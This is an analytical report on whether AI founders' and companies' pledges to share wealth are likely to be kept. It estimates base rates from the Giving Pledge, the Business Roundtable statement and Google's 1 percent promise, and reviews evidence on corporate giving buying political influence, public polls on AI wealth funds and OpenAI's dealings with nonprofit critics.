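Musk's version is "universal high income". In April 2026, he wrote that cheques from the federal government were "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". He argues that AI and robots will produce so much that prices would otherwise fall, so the government can hand out money without causing inflation. Colliander (2026), in *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare*, reports that economists rejected the plan. One problem is that people could lose their wages years before goods become cheap. Another is that robots can't make more land in the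 cities where people want to live.

Musk has not attached an amount, a tax or a draft law to the idea. If "high" meant $5,000 a month for every American, the cheques would total $20.4 trillion a year, about two thirds of what the American economy now produces. The government already has a way to send the payments, since it sent money to most households during the pandemic. But the plan has no funding, and Musk's companies would owe nothing unless Congress taxed them.

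### When one person leads the AI company and helped build the register

Altman runs OpenAI, whose models make it easier to imitate people online, and he cofounded World, which sells proof that someone is human. Investors already buy the two together, and in July Eightco held both World's token, WLD, and a $90 million indirect stake in OpenAI. Altman is the person best placed to reduce online impersonation, but he has ties to a business that grows as impersonation increases. This doesn't mean that anyone at OpenAI wants more fake people on the internet.

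The payer of a revocable dividend can threaten people's income. If the payer also ran the register, it could cut off individuals by declaring that their scans were duplicates or that they had broken the terms of service. Anyone who used the same ID for banking and work meetings could lose access to those too. The Kenyan groups complained that World's terms sent disputes to arbitration abroad, which is useless to someone trying to recover a few dollars.

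World's defenders can point out that the foundation is separate from OpenAI and that the cryptography is meant to keep World from tracking people across websites. Governments also abuse identity systems, and a refugee whose state has cancelled her passport might welcome an ID that no government controls. These are real advantages, but cryptography doesn't stop the operator from deciding where to put the Orbs, when to change the rules or whose ID to cancel.

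The cash trial that Altman backed divided the work more safely. Two local nonprofits made the payments, a survey centre at the University of Michigan conducted the main interviews, and participants who stopped answering questions still received their money. A global payout could separate the work in a similar way, with World or anyone else confirming that a person is new, and an independent body making the payments and continuing them until it has heard an appeal.

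## Estimating delivery from the record of similar promises

Even a good payment system is useless if the pledged money never arrives. Nobody can know whether a particular founder or company will keep a promise, but we can check the base rate, which is how often people have kept similar promises. If a builder honestly expects to finish your kitchen in six weeks, but the last ten kitchens took eleven weeks on average, eleven weeks is the better estimate.

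To form a base rate for a pledge:

1. Choose comparable promises before looking at how they turned out. They should resemble the pledge in who made them, what they offered and how easily the giver could back out.
2. Define delivery. Shares may leave the giver's hands years before a working charity receives any money, and a promise may reach a different recipient from the one the giver named.
3. Count every promise in the group, including those that people quietly dropped. Keep promises that are not yet due separate from those that are.
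4. Adjust for differences between the group and the pledge, and give a reason for each adjustment.

### The Giving Pledge

The largest group of comparable personal promises is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Billionaires who sign it commit to giving most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. The Giving Pledge's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this as a moral commitment that is not legally binding. The organization doesn't supervise signers, who may give to their own foundations or donor-advised funds.

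The Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that campaigns against inequality, reviewed the Giving Pledge's first 15 years in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025). The report counted 256 individuals, couples and families who had signed, 194 of them American. It focused on the 57 Americans who signed in 2010, because they had had the longest to give, and on the 22 American signers who had died.

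Of the 57 original signers, 32 were still billionaires. Their combined wealth had grown by 283 percent since 2010, or 166 percent after inflation, to $908 billion. On average they had given away 17.8 percent of their wealth. Only one couple among them, Laura and John Arnold, had given more than half.

The signers who had died are a better test, because their promises had come due. Eight of the 22 gave at least half of their wealth during their lives or through their estates, and the average was 43 percent. Collins and colleagues put 13 in the group that gave less, leaving one unaccounted for. Because the sample is small, the observed rate of 36 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 20 to 57 percent.

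Some of these estates are still paying. Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, died in 2018 with about $20 billion. His estate paid a $3.1 billion bequest seven years later, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026). With earlier gifts, his total giving comes to roughly $6 billion, or a little over a quarter of his wealth.

Collins and colleagues calculate the share that each signer has given away as follows:

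share given = gifts ÷ (gifts + current wealth)

This formula understates early gifts of stock because it values a gift on the day the donor made it but values the shares the donor kept at today's price. Suppose someone had $10 billion in 2010 and gave away half immediately. If the other $5 billion then grew by 283 percent, it would now be worth about $19 billion, and the formula would give 21 percent, even though the donor gave the promised half on the first day.

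The venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife Anne, for example, gave their foundation $34 million between 2001 and 2016, largely in shares of companies such as Amazon and Google. The shares rose so much that the foundation has been able to make an estimated $583 million in grants. Measured by contributions alone, the couple have given it only 0.3 percent of their wealth since signing.

The formula can also overstate what donors have delivered, because it counts gifts to their own foundations. Of the $206 billion that the original signers had given, about $164 billion went to private foundations and at least $5 billion to donor-advised funds. Only about 18 percent seems to have gone directly to working charities.

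Foundations distribute pledged money at different rates. The median foundation of a living original signer of the Giving Pledge paid out 9.2 percent of its assets in 2023, compared with a legal minimum of about 5 percent. The hotel heir Barron Hilton fulfilled his pledge by giving away 77 percent of his wealth. But he left most of it to a family foundation that made grants worth only about 4 percent of its assets that year.

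Lutz (2025) reports in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett's Giving Pledge* that the Giving Pledge complained that the review relied on incomplete data and excluded gifts to foundations. The first complaint is fair, and Collins and colleagues accept that they missed anonymous gifts. The second is hard to reconcile with their total, which includes $164 billion in gifts to foundations.

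### Withdrawals and changes of recipient

Enthusiasm for the Giving Pledge has faded. Four people or families signed in 2024 and 14 in 2025 (Angelo 2026, *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*). The investor Peter Thiel says he has "gently encouraged" signers to withdraw. The organization behind the pledge replied that many signers have already met their commitments, but it doesn't track their giving, so outsiders can't easily check this.

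Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* reports that the letter of Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disappeared from the pledge's website in 2024 without explanation. The next year, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle said he was "amending" his commitment so he could fund his own research institute. A count based only on the current list of signers would miss anyone who had left.

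In 2006, Buffett made what he called an "irrevocable" promise of yearly gifts to the Gates Foundation, on conditions that included Bill or Melinda Gates remaining active there. He donated $48 billion over nearly two decades but gave the foundation nothing in July 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation*. He instead gave shares worth just under $6 billion to four foundations connected with his family.

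Buffett still looks reliable if delivery means giving to charity. In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) promised more than 99 percent of his wealth to philanthropy, and he now plans to give away his remaining shares by the end of 2034. The Gates Foundation received $4.6 billion from him in 2025, but anyone who had planned a vaccination programme around his next gift to it would have had to find the money elsewhere.

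The pledge's record also doesn't show that signing makes people give more. The investor George Soros never signed, yet he has given away about 76 percent of his wealth, compared with Buffett's 30 percent, according to Forbes estimates cited by Fortune (2026). A base rate can help predict how much signers will give, but estimating how much they would have given anyway requires a comparison with similar people who didn't sign.

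### The Business Roundtable's promise to stakeholders

Companies also make promises that mention no sum, such as OpenAI's commitment to "broadly distributed benefits". The best comparison for these is a statement that 181 chief executives signed in August 2019 through the Business Roundtable, an association of leaders of large American companies. They committed to delivering value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

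Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) argued in *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* that executives who really meant to change their companies' purpose would have consulted their boards before signing the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose. They asked the companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said their board had not approved it.

For *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) read more than 600 documents from the 128 listed American companies that had signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose. In the two years after the statement, 105 of the companies updated their governance guidelines. Only nine of these changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that put shareholders first. Directors' pay remained closely tied to the share price,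 and the researchers found no company that linked pay to a goal for stakeholders.

Company sales are a harder test, because executives negotiating a sale have a last chance to insist on severance pay or job protection for their staff. Bebchuk and Tallarita, working with Kobi Kastiel, examined more than 100 sales to private equity firms in states whose laws let directors consider stakeholders. A second study by the three covered more than 100 sales worth at least $1 billion each from the first 20 months of the Covid pandemic. In both, the executives won large gains for shareholders, and often for themselves, but very little protection for employees. This is evidence about how executives in general use their discretion, since the samples were not limited to companies that had signed the statement.

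The companies' main defence is that they were already doing what the statement described. Shareholders of 26 signatories filed proposals about putting it into practice, and all 26 companies opposed them. Seventeen said they already followed its principles. Apple told regulators that its chief executive's signature "did not represent a shift in strategy". The Roundtable says its members have kept their commitments.

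Signatories may already have been treating stakeholders unusually well, since governance guidelines reveal little about how a warehouse treats its workers. The accounting researchers Aneesh Raghunandan and Shiva Rajgopal tested this by comparing publicly listed signatories with other companies in the same industries. The signatories had broken environmental and labour rules more often, paid more in penalties and spent more on lobbying. Large companies attract more inspections, which may explain part of the gap, but the comparison does not support the claim that signatories were treating stakeholders unusually well.

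Even if the defence is right, a promise to carry on as before gives nobody anything new.

### Google's 1 percent

The closest precedent from a technology company is the letter Google's founders wrote to investors in 2004, before its stock market listing. They said they intended to contribute employees' time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form" to a new foundation. They hoped the foundation might one day have a greater effect on the world than Google itself.

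In 2005 Google gave $90 million to a charity, the Google Foundation. The company put most of its philanthropic work in Google.org, a division that could also lobby and invest in businesses, much as Anthropic has put its share fund in a company it owns. After a few years Google.org shifted much of its effort to engineering projects, including a tool that estimated the spread of flu from Google searches.

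The profit half of the promise is easier to check. In 2017, Google promised $1 billion in grants to nonprofits over five years. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned about $194 billion after tax from 2017 to 2021, so 1 percent would have been $1.94 billion. The grants came to roughly half of that. Google also gives charities free advertising and its employees' time, and if it valued these generously, it could probably claim to have exceeded 1 percent.

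The equity half has fared worse, as far as outsiders can tell. Alphabet's market value passed $3 trillion in 2025, making 1 percent of it worth $30 billion. Google does not appear to have put anything close to that in a charity, or to have published an account of the promised shares. Because the promise included the words "in some form", it is hard to say whether Google kept it.

### Arrangements that lasted

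Some owners have permanently given away control of large companies. Foundations that have no owners control several of Denmark's biggest firms, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The founder gives the foundation a controlling block of shares and can't take it back. A public authority supervises the foundation, whose board must follow its charter.

The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and it inherited his brewery when he died in 1887. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters chooses the foundation's directors from among its members, so neither the family nor the company's managers can fill the board with allies. The foundation still controls Carlsberg almost 140 years later, but in 2007 it amended its charter so that it could own less than half of the company's capital while keeping most of the votes.

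These foundations protect capital better than they distribute it. The Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded about 10 billion kroner (roughly $1.4 billion) in 2024, about 1 percent of its wealth. The famous examples are also survivors, because people rarely write about foundations whose only company went bankrupt.

A regulator can make a company deliver, as happened with American health insurers. Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit, moved most of its business into a for-profit company called WellPoint in 1993 without giving a comparable sum to charity. Consumer groups and state officials objected that the public was losing charitable assets. In 1996, as part of the final conversion, more than $3 billion went to two new foundations, which sold most of their WellPoint stock over the following years. Both still make grants for health care in California.

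New York's experience shows the risk of relying on the state. When the insurer Empire Blue Cross converted in 2002, the legislature took 95 percent of the proceeds for the state, largely to fund raises for health care workers, and left 5 percent for a charitable foundation. The workers may well have deserved the money, but the law on charitable assets had led people to expect something else.

### What separates kept promises from broken ones

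Whether the assets have already been transferred makes the biggest difference to whether a promise is kept. Jacobsen's foundation owned his shares outright, while Google's founders announced an intention and left the equity with the company. Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, moved most of it to his foundation in 1984, long before the Giving Pledge existed. He was the only one of the 22 signers who gave away everything before he died.

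Transferring assets is less useful if the giver still runs the recipient. Collins and colleagues describe how the investor Carl Icahn gave one of his charities $100 million of stock in a private railcar company in 1997. In 2005, as the company prepared to list on the stock market, the charity sold the shares back to him for the same $100 million, mostly on credit. They were worth $150 million immediately after the listing. The charity earned $53 million in interest on the loan, but independent trustees would have had good reason to wait for the listing and sell at the higher price.

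A deadline helps get pledged money spent, but it is not enough on its own. Feeney's foundation set out to spend everything, and it closed in 2020. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, promised $10 billion to fight climate change by 2030, but his fund had spent only about a quarter of it by December 2026, according to *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026* (John, 2026). Spending the rest in four years would take nearly $1.9 billion a year, more than four times the average so far. Because the pledge has a deadline, anyone can see that the fund is behind.

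An outside monitor needs the power to enforce pledges as well as track them. California's officials could withhold approval from Blue Cross, while the Institute for Policy Studies can only publish its findings.

This evidence comes from a few cases, and people who accept strict terms may already be more determined to give. Jacobsen might have supported science just as faithfully without a foundation, but he could not have required his heirs to do the same.

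### A hypothetical $100 billion pledge

Suppose a founder worth $200 billion makes a revocable promise to give half of that, $100 billion, to charity. The record of the Giving Pledge suggests a range for how much the founder would actually give. The low estimate comes from the living original signers, and the high one from the signers who died.

1. **Find how much leaves the founder's hands.** At 17.8 percent of $200 billion, it is $35.6 billion. At 43 percent, it is $86 billion.
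2. **Separate direct gifts.** If 18 percent goes straight to working charities, they receive $6.4 billion or $15.5 billion. The remaining $29.2 billion or $70.5 billion goes to foundations and donor-advised funds.
3. **Estimate what the foundations pay out in ten years.** The median payout was 9.2 percent a year for living signers' foundations and 6.5 percent for those of the signers who died. A foundation that pays out a fraction *r* of its remaining assets each year distributes 1 − (1 − *r*)^10 of them in ten years, ignoring investment returns. This is 62 percent or 49 percent, which gives $18.1 billion or $34.5 billion.
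4. **Add the direct gifts and the payouts.** Working charities receive about $24 billion or $50 billion within ten years of the transfers.

A reasonable first guess is that a quarter to a half of the headline sum would reach working charities in that time. The low estimate probably understates the final total, because living signers can still give more and the formula undervalues early gifts of stock. The high estimate may be too high, because very generous signers such as Feeney raise the average.

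Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan are a less favourable comparison. Like many AI founders, they hold most of their wealth in one fast-growing company. By the same formula, they had given away about 5 percent of their wealth by 2025. A founder who gave away the same share would deliver only about $11 billion of the promised $100 billion.

The table shows what would happen if the founder instead transferred the whole $100 billion to an independent foundation on the first day, again ignoring investment returns.

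| Terms of the transfer | Reaches working charities in ten years |
|---|---|
| Pays out 1 percent a year | $10 billion |
| Pays out 5 percent a year | $40 billion |
| Must spend everything within ten years | $100 billion |

The pace in the first row is close to the recent pace of both the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation. In that row, the foundation would deliver less over ten years than either estimate for the revocable promise, but it would still have $90 billion that the founder could not take back.

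The range also needs adjusting for the size of the promise. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Signers who gave away 17.8 or 43 percent of theirs would have delivered only 22 or 54 percent of a pledge that large. Anyone who expects the founders to give 70 percent of the shares they pledged needs a reason to think they will behave differently from earlier signers. A large transfer to independent charities soon after their lockup ends would be a good reason.

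## Checking whether giving buys influence

A company could pay everything it promised and still become harder to challenge, because legislators, charities and regulators may go easier on a generous donor. The best evidence comes from ordinary charitable giving by large American companies.

### Grants that follow committee seats

In 2010, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a California congressman. Baca sat on the House Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was fighting Visa and Mastercard over credit card fees. One small gift proves very little, but *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) looked for the same pattern in the grants of 324 corporate foundations between 1998 and 2014.

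The researchers used lobbying reports to find the issues each company cared about most, and committee lists to find the House members who dealt with those issues. Tax returns showed how much each company's foundation gave to charities in each member's district. The researchers then tracked each foundation's giving in each district over time. A bank with thousands of staff in New York has good reasons to support charities there, but those reasons don't change when a local representative joins the banking committee.

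When a representative's committees covered 1 percent more of a company's issues, the company's foundation gave about 0.04 percent more in the representative's district in the strictest comparison. Contributions from the company's political action committee, which go to candidates' campaigns, rose by about 0.64 percent. Both kinds of giving fell when an established representative left Congress and recovered as the successor gained seniority.

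To estimate how much charity is political, Bertrand and colleagues assume that campaign contributions are entirely political and that politically motivated charity responds just as strongly to committee seats:

political share of charity = 0.040 ÷ 0.637 = 6.3 percent

The plausible range is 2.7 to 10.4 percent. American companies gave about $18 billion to charity in 2014, so the estimate implies that $1.13 billion of that was political, about two and a half times what their political action committees gave to candidates that year.

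By this estimate, more than nine tenths of corporate giving had no political motive. But the estimate depends on the second assumption. If a committee seat makes campaign money twice as useful as it makes charity, the political share doubles to 12.6 percent. The data also leave out direct donations by companies. Companies don't have to disclose who receives these, so one with something to hide would probably give this way. Bertrand and colleagues also did not measure whether the legislators did anything in return.

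### Charities that comment alongside their donors

A second study comes closer to measuring results. American agencies must publish most proposed rules and consider public comments before finalizing them. An official may well take an argument more seriously when both a bank and a housing charity make it, without knowing that the bank funds the charity.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments on rules from 2003 to 2016 with foundation grants. The sample included 892 large companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received corporate grants. A company and a nonprofit were 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule if the company's foundation had given the nonprofit a grant that year or the year before, relative to an average of 0.175 percent for all possible pairs. Grants made the year after the comments showed no such link in the strictest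 test.

A recipient's comment was also slightly closer in wording to its donor's after a grant than at other times, by about 6 percent of a standard deviation. When a recent recipient commented on the same rule as the company, the agency's published discussion was closer to the company's comment by about 16 percent of a standard deviation, and agencies that usually name commenters mentioned the company about a third more often.

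The change in recipients' wording is small and barely distinguishable from chance, so the study is stronger evidence that grants affect who speaks up than that they change what people think. The agency's discussion is also separate from the rule itself, so a company could get a long and respectful answer without getting the rule it wanted.

Companies might be paying charities to change their views, or funding charities that already agree with them. Bertrand and colleagues point out that even funding charities that already agree can mislead a regulator who doesn't know about the money, because those charities can afford to comment and other groups may not. Requiring commenters to name their large donors would be an inexpensive remedy.

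Some individual cases look worse than the averages. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, the association went from calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear". Save the Children dropped its campaign for soda taxes in 2010, the year after it received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo.

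The average foundation in the 2020 study gave almost $6 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in eight months of 2026, so charities have much more to gain from pleasing it. Such large sums also attract journalists, which makes a secret deal riskier.

### Goodwill after a scandal

Past generosity may also protect a company when it does something wrong. The management researchers Paul Godfrey, Craig Merrill and Jared Hansen examined 178 legal and regulatory actions against American companies between 1993 and 2003. Share prices fell less at companies with a record of good works for society at large. Good works aimed at customers, suppliers and other business partners gave no such protection.

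Investors might simply expect a well-liked company to recover faster, but Harrison Hong and Inessa Liskovich found a similar pattern among prosecutors. In foreign bribery cases, American companies with better scores for social responsibility paid smaller fines, even though their good works were unrelated to the bribes. But it is hard to rule out that these companies cooperated more or hired better lawyers.

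A good reputation can hurt a company when a scandal contradicts it. Jay Janney and Steve Gove studied companies caught backdating stock options, a way of secretly raising executives' pay. A general reputation for responsibility softened the fall in share price, but companies known for good governance suffered more. By analogy, donations to hospitals might help an AI company after a privacy scandal, while a company that had built its name on safety could be hurt more by a dangerous model.

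### What Americans say about sharing the gains

The most widely reported poll on sharing AI wealth found 69 percent support for the central idea of the Sanders bill. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) questioned 1,690 American adults on June 18 and 19, but this figure comes from only the 849 who read that "a Senator" had proposed requiring AI companies to transfer half their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". The other 841 read the same question with Bernie Sanders's name in it, and 64 percent were in favour.

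That five-point gap could be due to chance, given the size of the two groups. The gap was wider among Republicans, whose support fell from 59 to 48 percent, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

The wording probably raised support in both versions. "Owned by the American public" sounds better than "owned by the government", and the question didn't mention any cost to pension funds or investment. It also offered no "not sure" option. Most of the 69 percent chose "somewhat support", as people often do when they have no settled view. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the question as being about "forcing" companies to hand over stock, a harsher word that respondents never saw.

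Other polls show how much the question matters:

- In February 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) asked voters about a wealth fund "owned by the federal government" and let them say they weren't sure. Support was 36 percent, opposition 37 percent, and 27 percent were unsure.
- That August, only 23 percent of voters thought it appropriate for the government to take a significant stake in a private company, according to Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025). In the same month, The Washington Times (2025) reported a poll of 600 people in which 71 percent backed government stakes, after the administration had taken one in the chipmaker Intel.
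- In early June 2026, people could tick any number of AI policies from a list. A tax on AI that would pay for a dividend came first, but with only 39.9 percent, in Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026).

Americans seem to like the idea of sharing AI's gains, but the polls don't show that a firm majority wants half of every large AI company.

People can also support a transfer without trusting the company that offers it. No published survey appears to have tested whether a pledge to share money raises trust in the company that makes it. In the closest one, from August 2026, 51 percent of Americans told Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that polls the public about corporate behaviour, that a pause in development would increase their trust in AI companies, though only 18 percent said it would do so by a lot. A pause delays a company's work and addresses worries about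 safety, so a gift of money might have a quite different effect. Respondents were also predicting their own reactions, which people do poorly.

People who doubt an AI company's motives for proposing regulations may also doubt its motives for giving away shares. Among Verasight's respondents, 43 percent thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly for their own benefit, only 9 percent thought they did so mainly to protect the public, and a third were unsure.

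The same survey suggests that money would not satisfy the public's wish for control. Eighty-one percent of respondents wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky AI system. Since 69 percent wanted the stock transfer, at least half must have wanted both.

A better survey would randomly show some people a company's pledge and others a neutral description of the company, then ask everyone how much they trust the company and how strictly the government should regulate it. If people who saw the pledge favored looser regulation, that would be direct evidence of a legitimacy offset.

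### OpenAI and its nonprofit critics

Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, spent much of 2025 urging the state's attorney general to protect the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit during OpenAI's restructuring. It wanted an independent foundation like those created by the Blue Cross conversion.

OpenAI was building its own ties with community groups. In April 2025, it appointed an advisory commission that included Dolores Huerta, a labour leader, and Robert Ross, who had run one of the two Blue Cross foundations. The commission consulted local organizations and reported in July. OpenAI then set up the community fund from which the Foundation made its December grants, which recipients could spend as they liked.

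Meanwhile, in defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. They included the San Francisco Foundation, a leading member of the coalition, and Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena that covered private messages about a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said the dispute had made it hard for his group to get insurance.

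OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that several groups had begun opposing the restructuring after Musk sued. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding their campaigns. Encode and The Midas Project said he was not. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the subpoenas intimidation, and Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

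It is normal to ask who funds a group that intervenes in a lawsuit, especially when the opponent is the world's richest man. It is much less clear why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill that was not part of the case. Whatever the motive, answering such a demand can cost a small nonprofit a large part of its budget.

Not For Private Gain and Eyes on OpenAI have both kept criticizing the company despite the grants and subpoenas. But this is evidence only about groups that were willing to speak. A charity that quietly decided not to join the coalition because it hoped for a grant or feared a lawsuit would leave no record.

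Anthropic's pledges could create a similar problem without any pressure from the company. Many of the people best able to judge its safety claims work at nonprofits that may soon receive money from its founders and staff. A report that hurt Anthropic's share price would shrink the donations those nonprofits hope to get.

### Signs of influence and their innocent causes

The examples in this table come from the case studies that Bertrand and colleagues collected.

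| Sign | Example | Innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants arrive around a regulatory decision | A Florida power company doubled its gifts to the state branch of the NAACP, a civil rights group, while asking regulators for weaker energy-saving goals | Charities and companies budget by the year, and a large company nearly always has some decision pending | Whether the donor gave as much when nothing was at stake |
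| Funding depends on staying friendly | Peabody Coal cut off an NAACP branch that had criticized coal, explaining that "we only give money to our friends" | The project ended or did badly, or the donor had less to give | The grant agreement, and whether the donor also dropped groups that had said nothing |
| The same people sit on both boards | A Mobil employee was a director of the National Safety Council, whose board had passed a resolution Mobil wanted | Charities need directors who know the subject, and new foundations often start with people the founder trusts | Whether insiders leave the room when a vote affects the company |

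The timing of a gift is the easiest sign of bought influence to misread. Boeing commented on 1,174 federal rules in 14 years, or about 84 a year, so almost any grant it made would have fallen within a few weeks of a comment. OpenAI's community fund was accepting applications in September 2025, weeks before two attorneys general decided whether to oppose the company's restructuring. That timing looks suspicious, but the advisory commission's July report could also plausibly explain it.

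The proposed government stake raises the same question. Nolan (2026) reports in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* that Sam Altman discussed it with officials in June 2026 as part of wider talks about regulating AI. Nolan observes that giving away a small stake before a stock market listing would cost OpenAI relatively little and earn it a lot of political goodwill. However, Altman had been promoting public stakes in companies long before those talks.

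The OpenAI Foundation has an unusual justification for sharing directors with the company. It is supposed to control the company, so its directors need to know what the company is doing. But sharing directors also makes it awkward for the Foundation to fund research that might embarrass the company. A separate grants committee with no company directors on it would reduce this problem without weakening the Foundation's control.

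Conditions on criticism are the hardest to find because they may be in a private contract or unwritten. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares under the company's exit agreements if they criticized it. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. An evaluator can ask for a fund's standard grant agreement and check whether a recipient that publicly criticized the company had its grant renewed.
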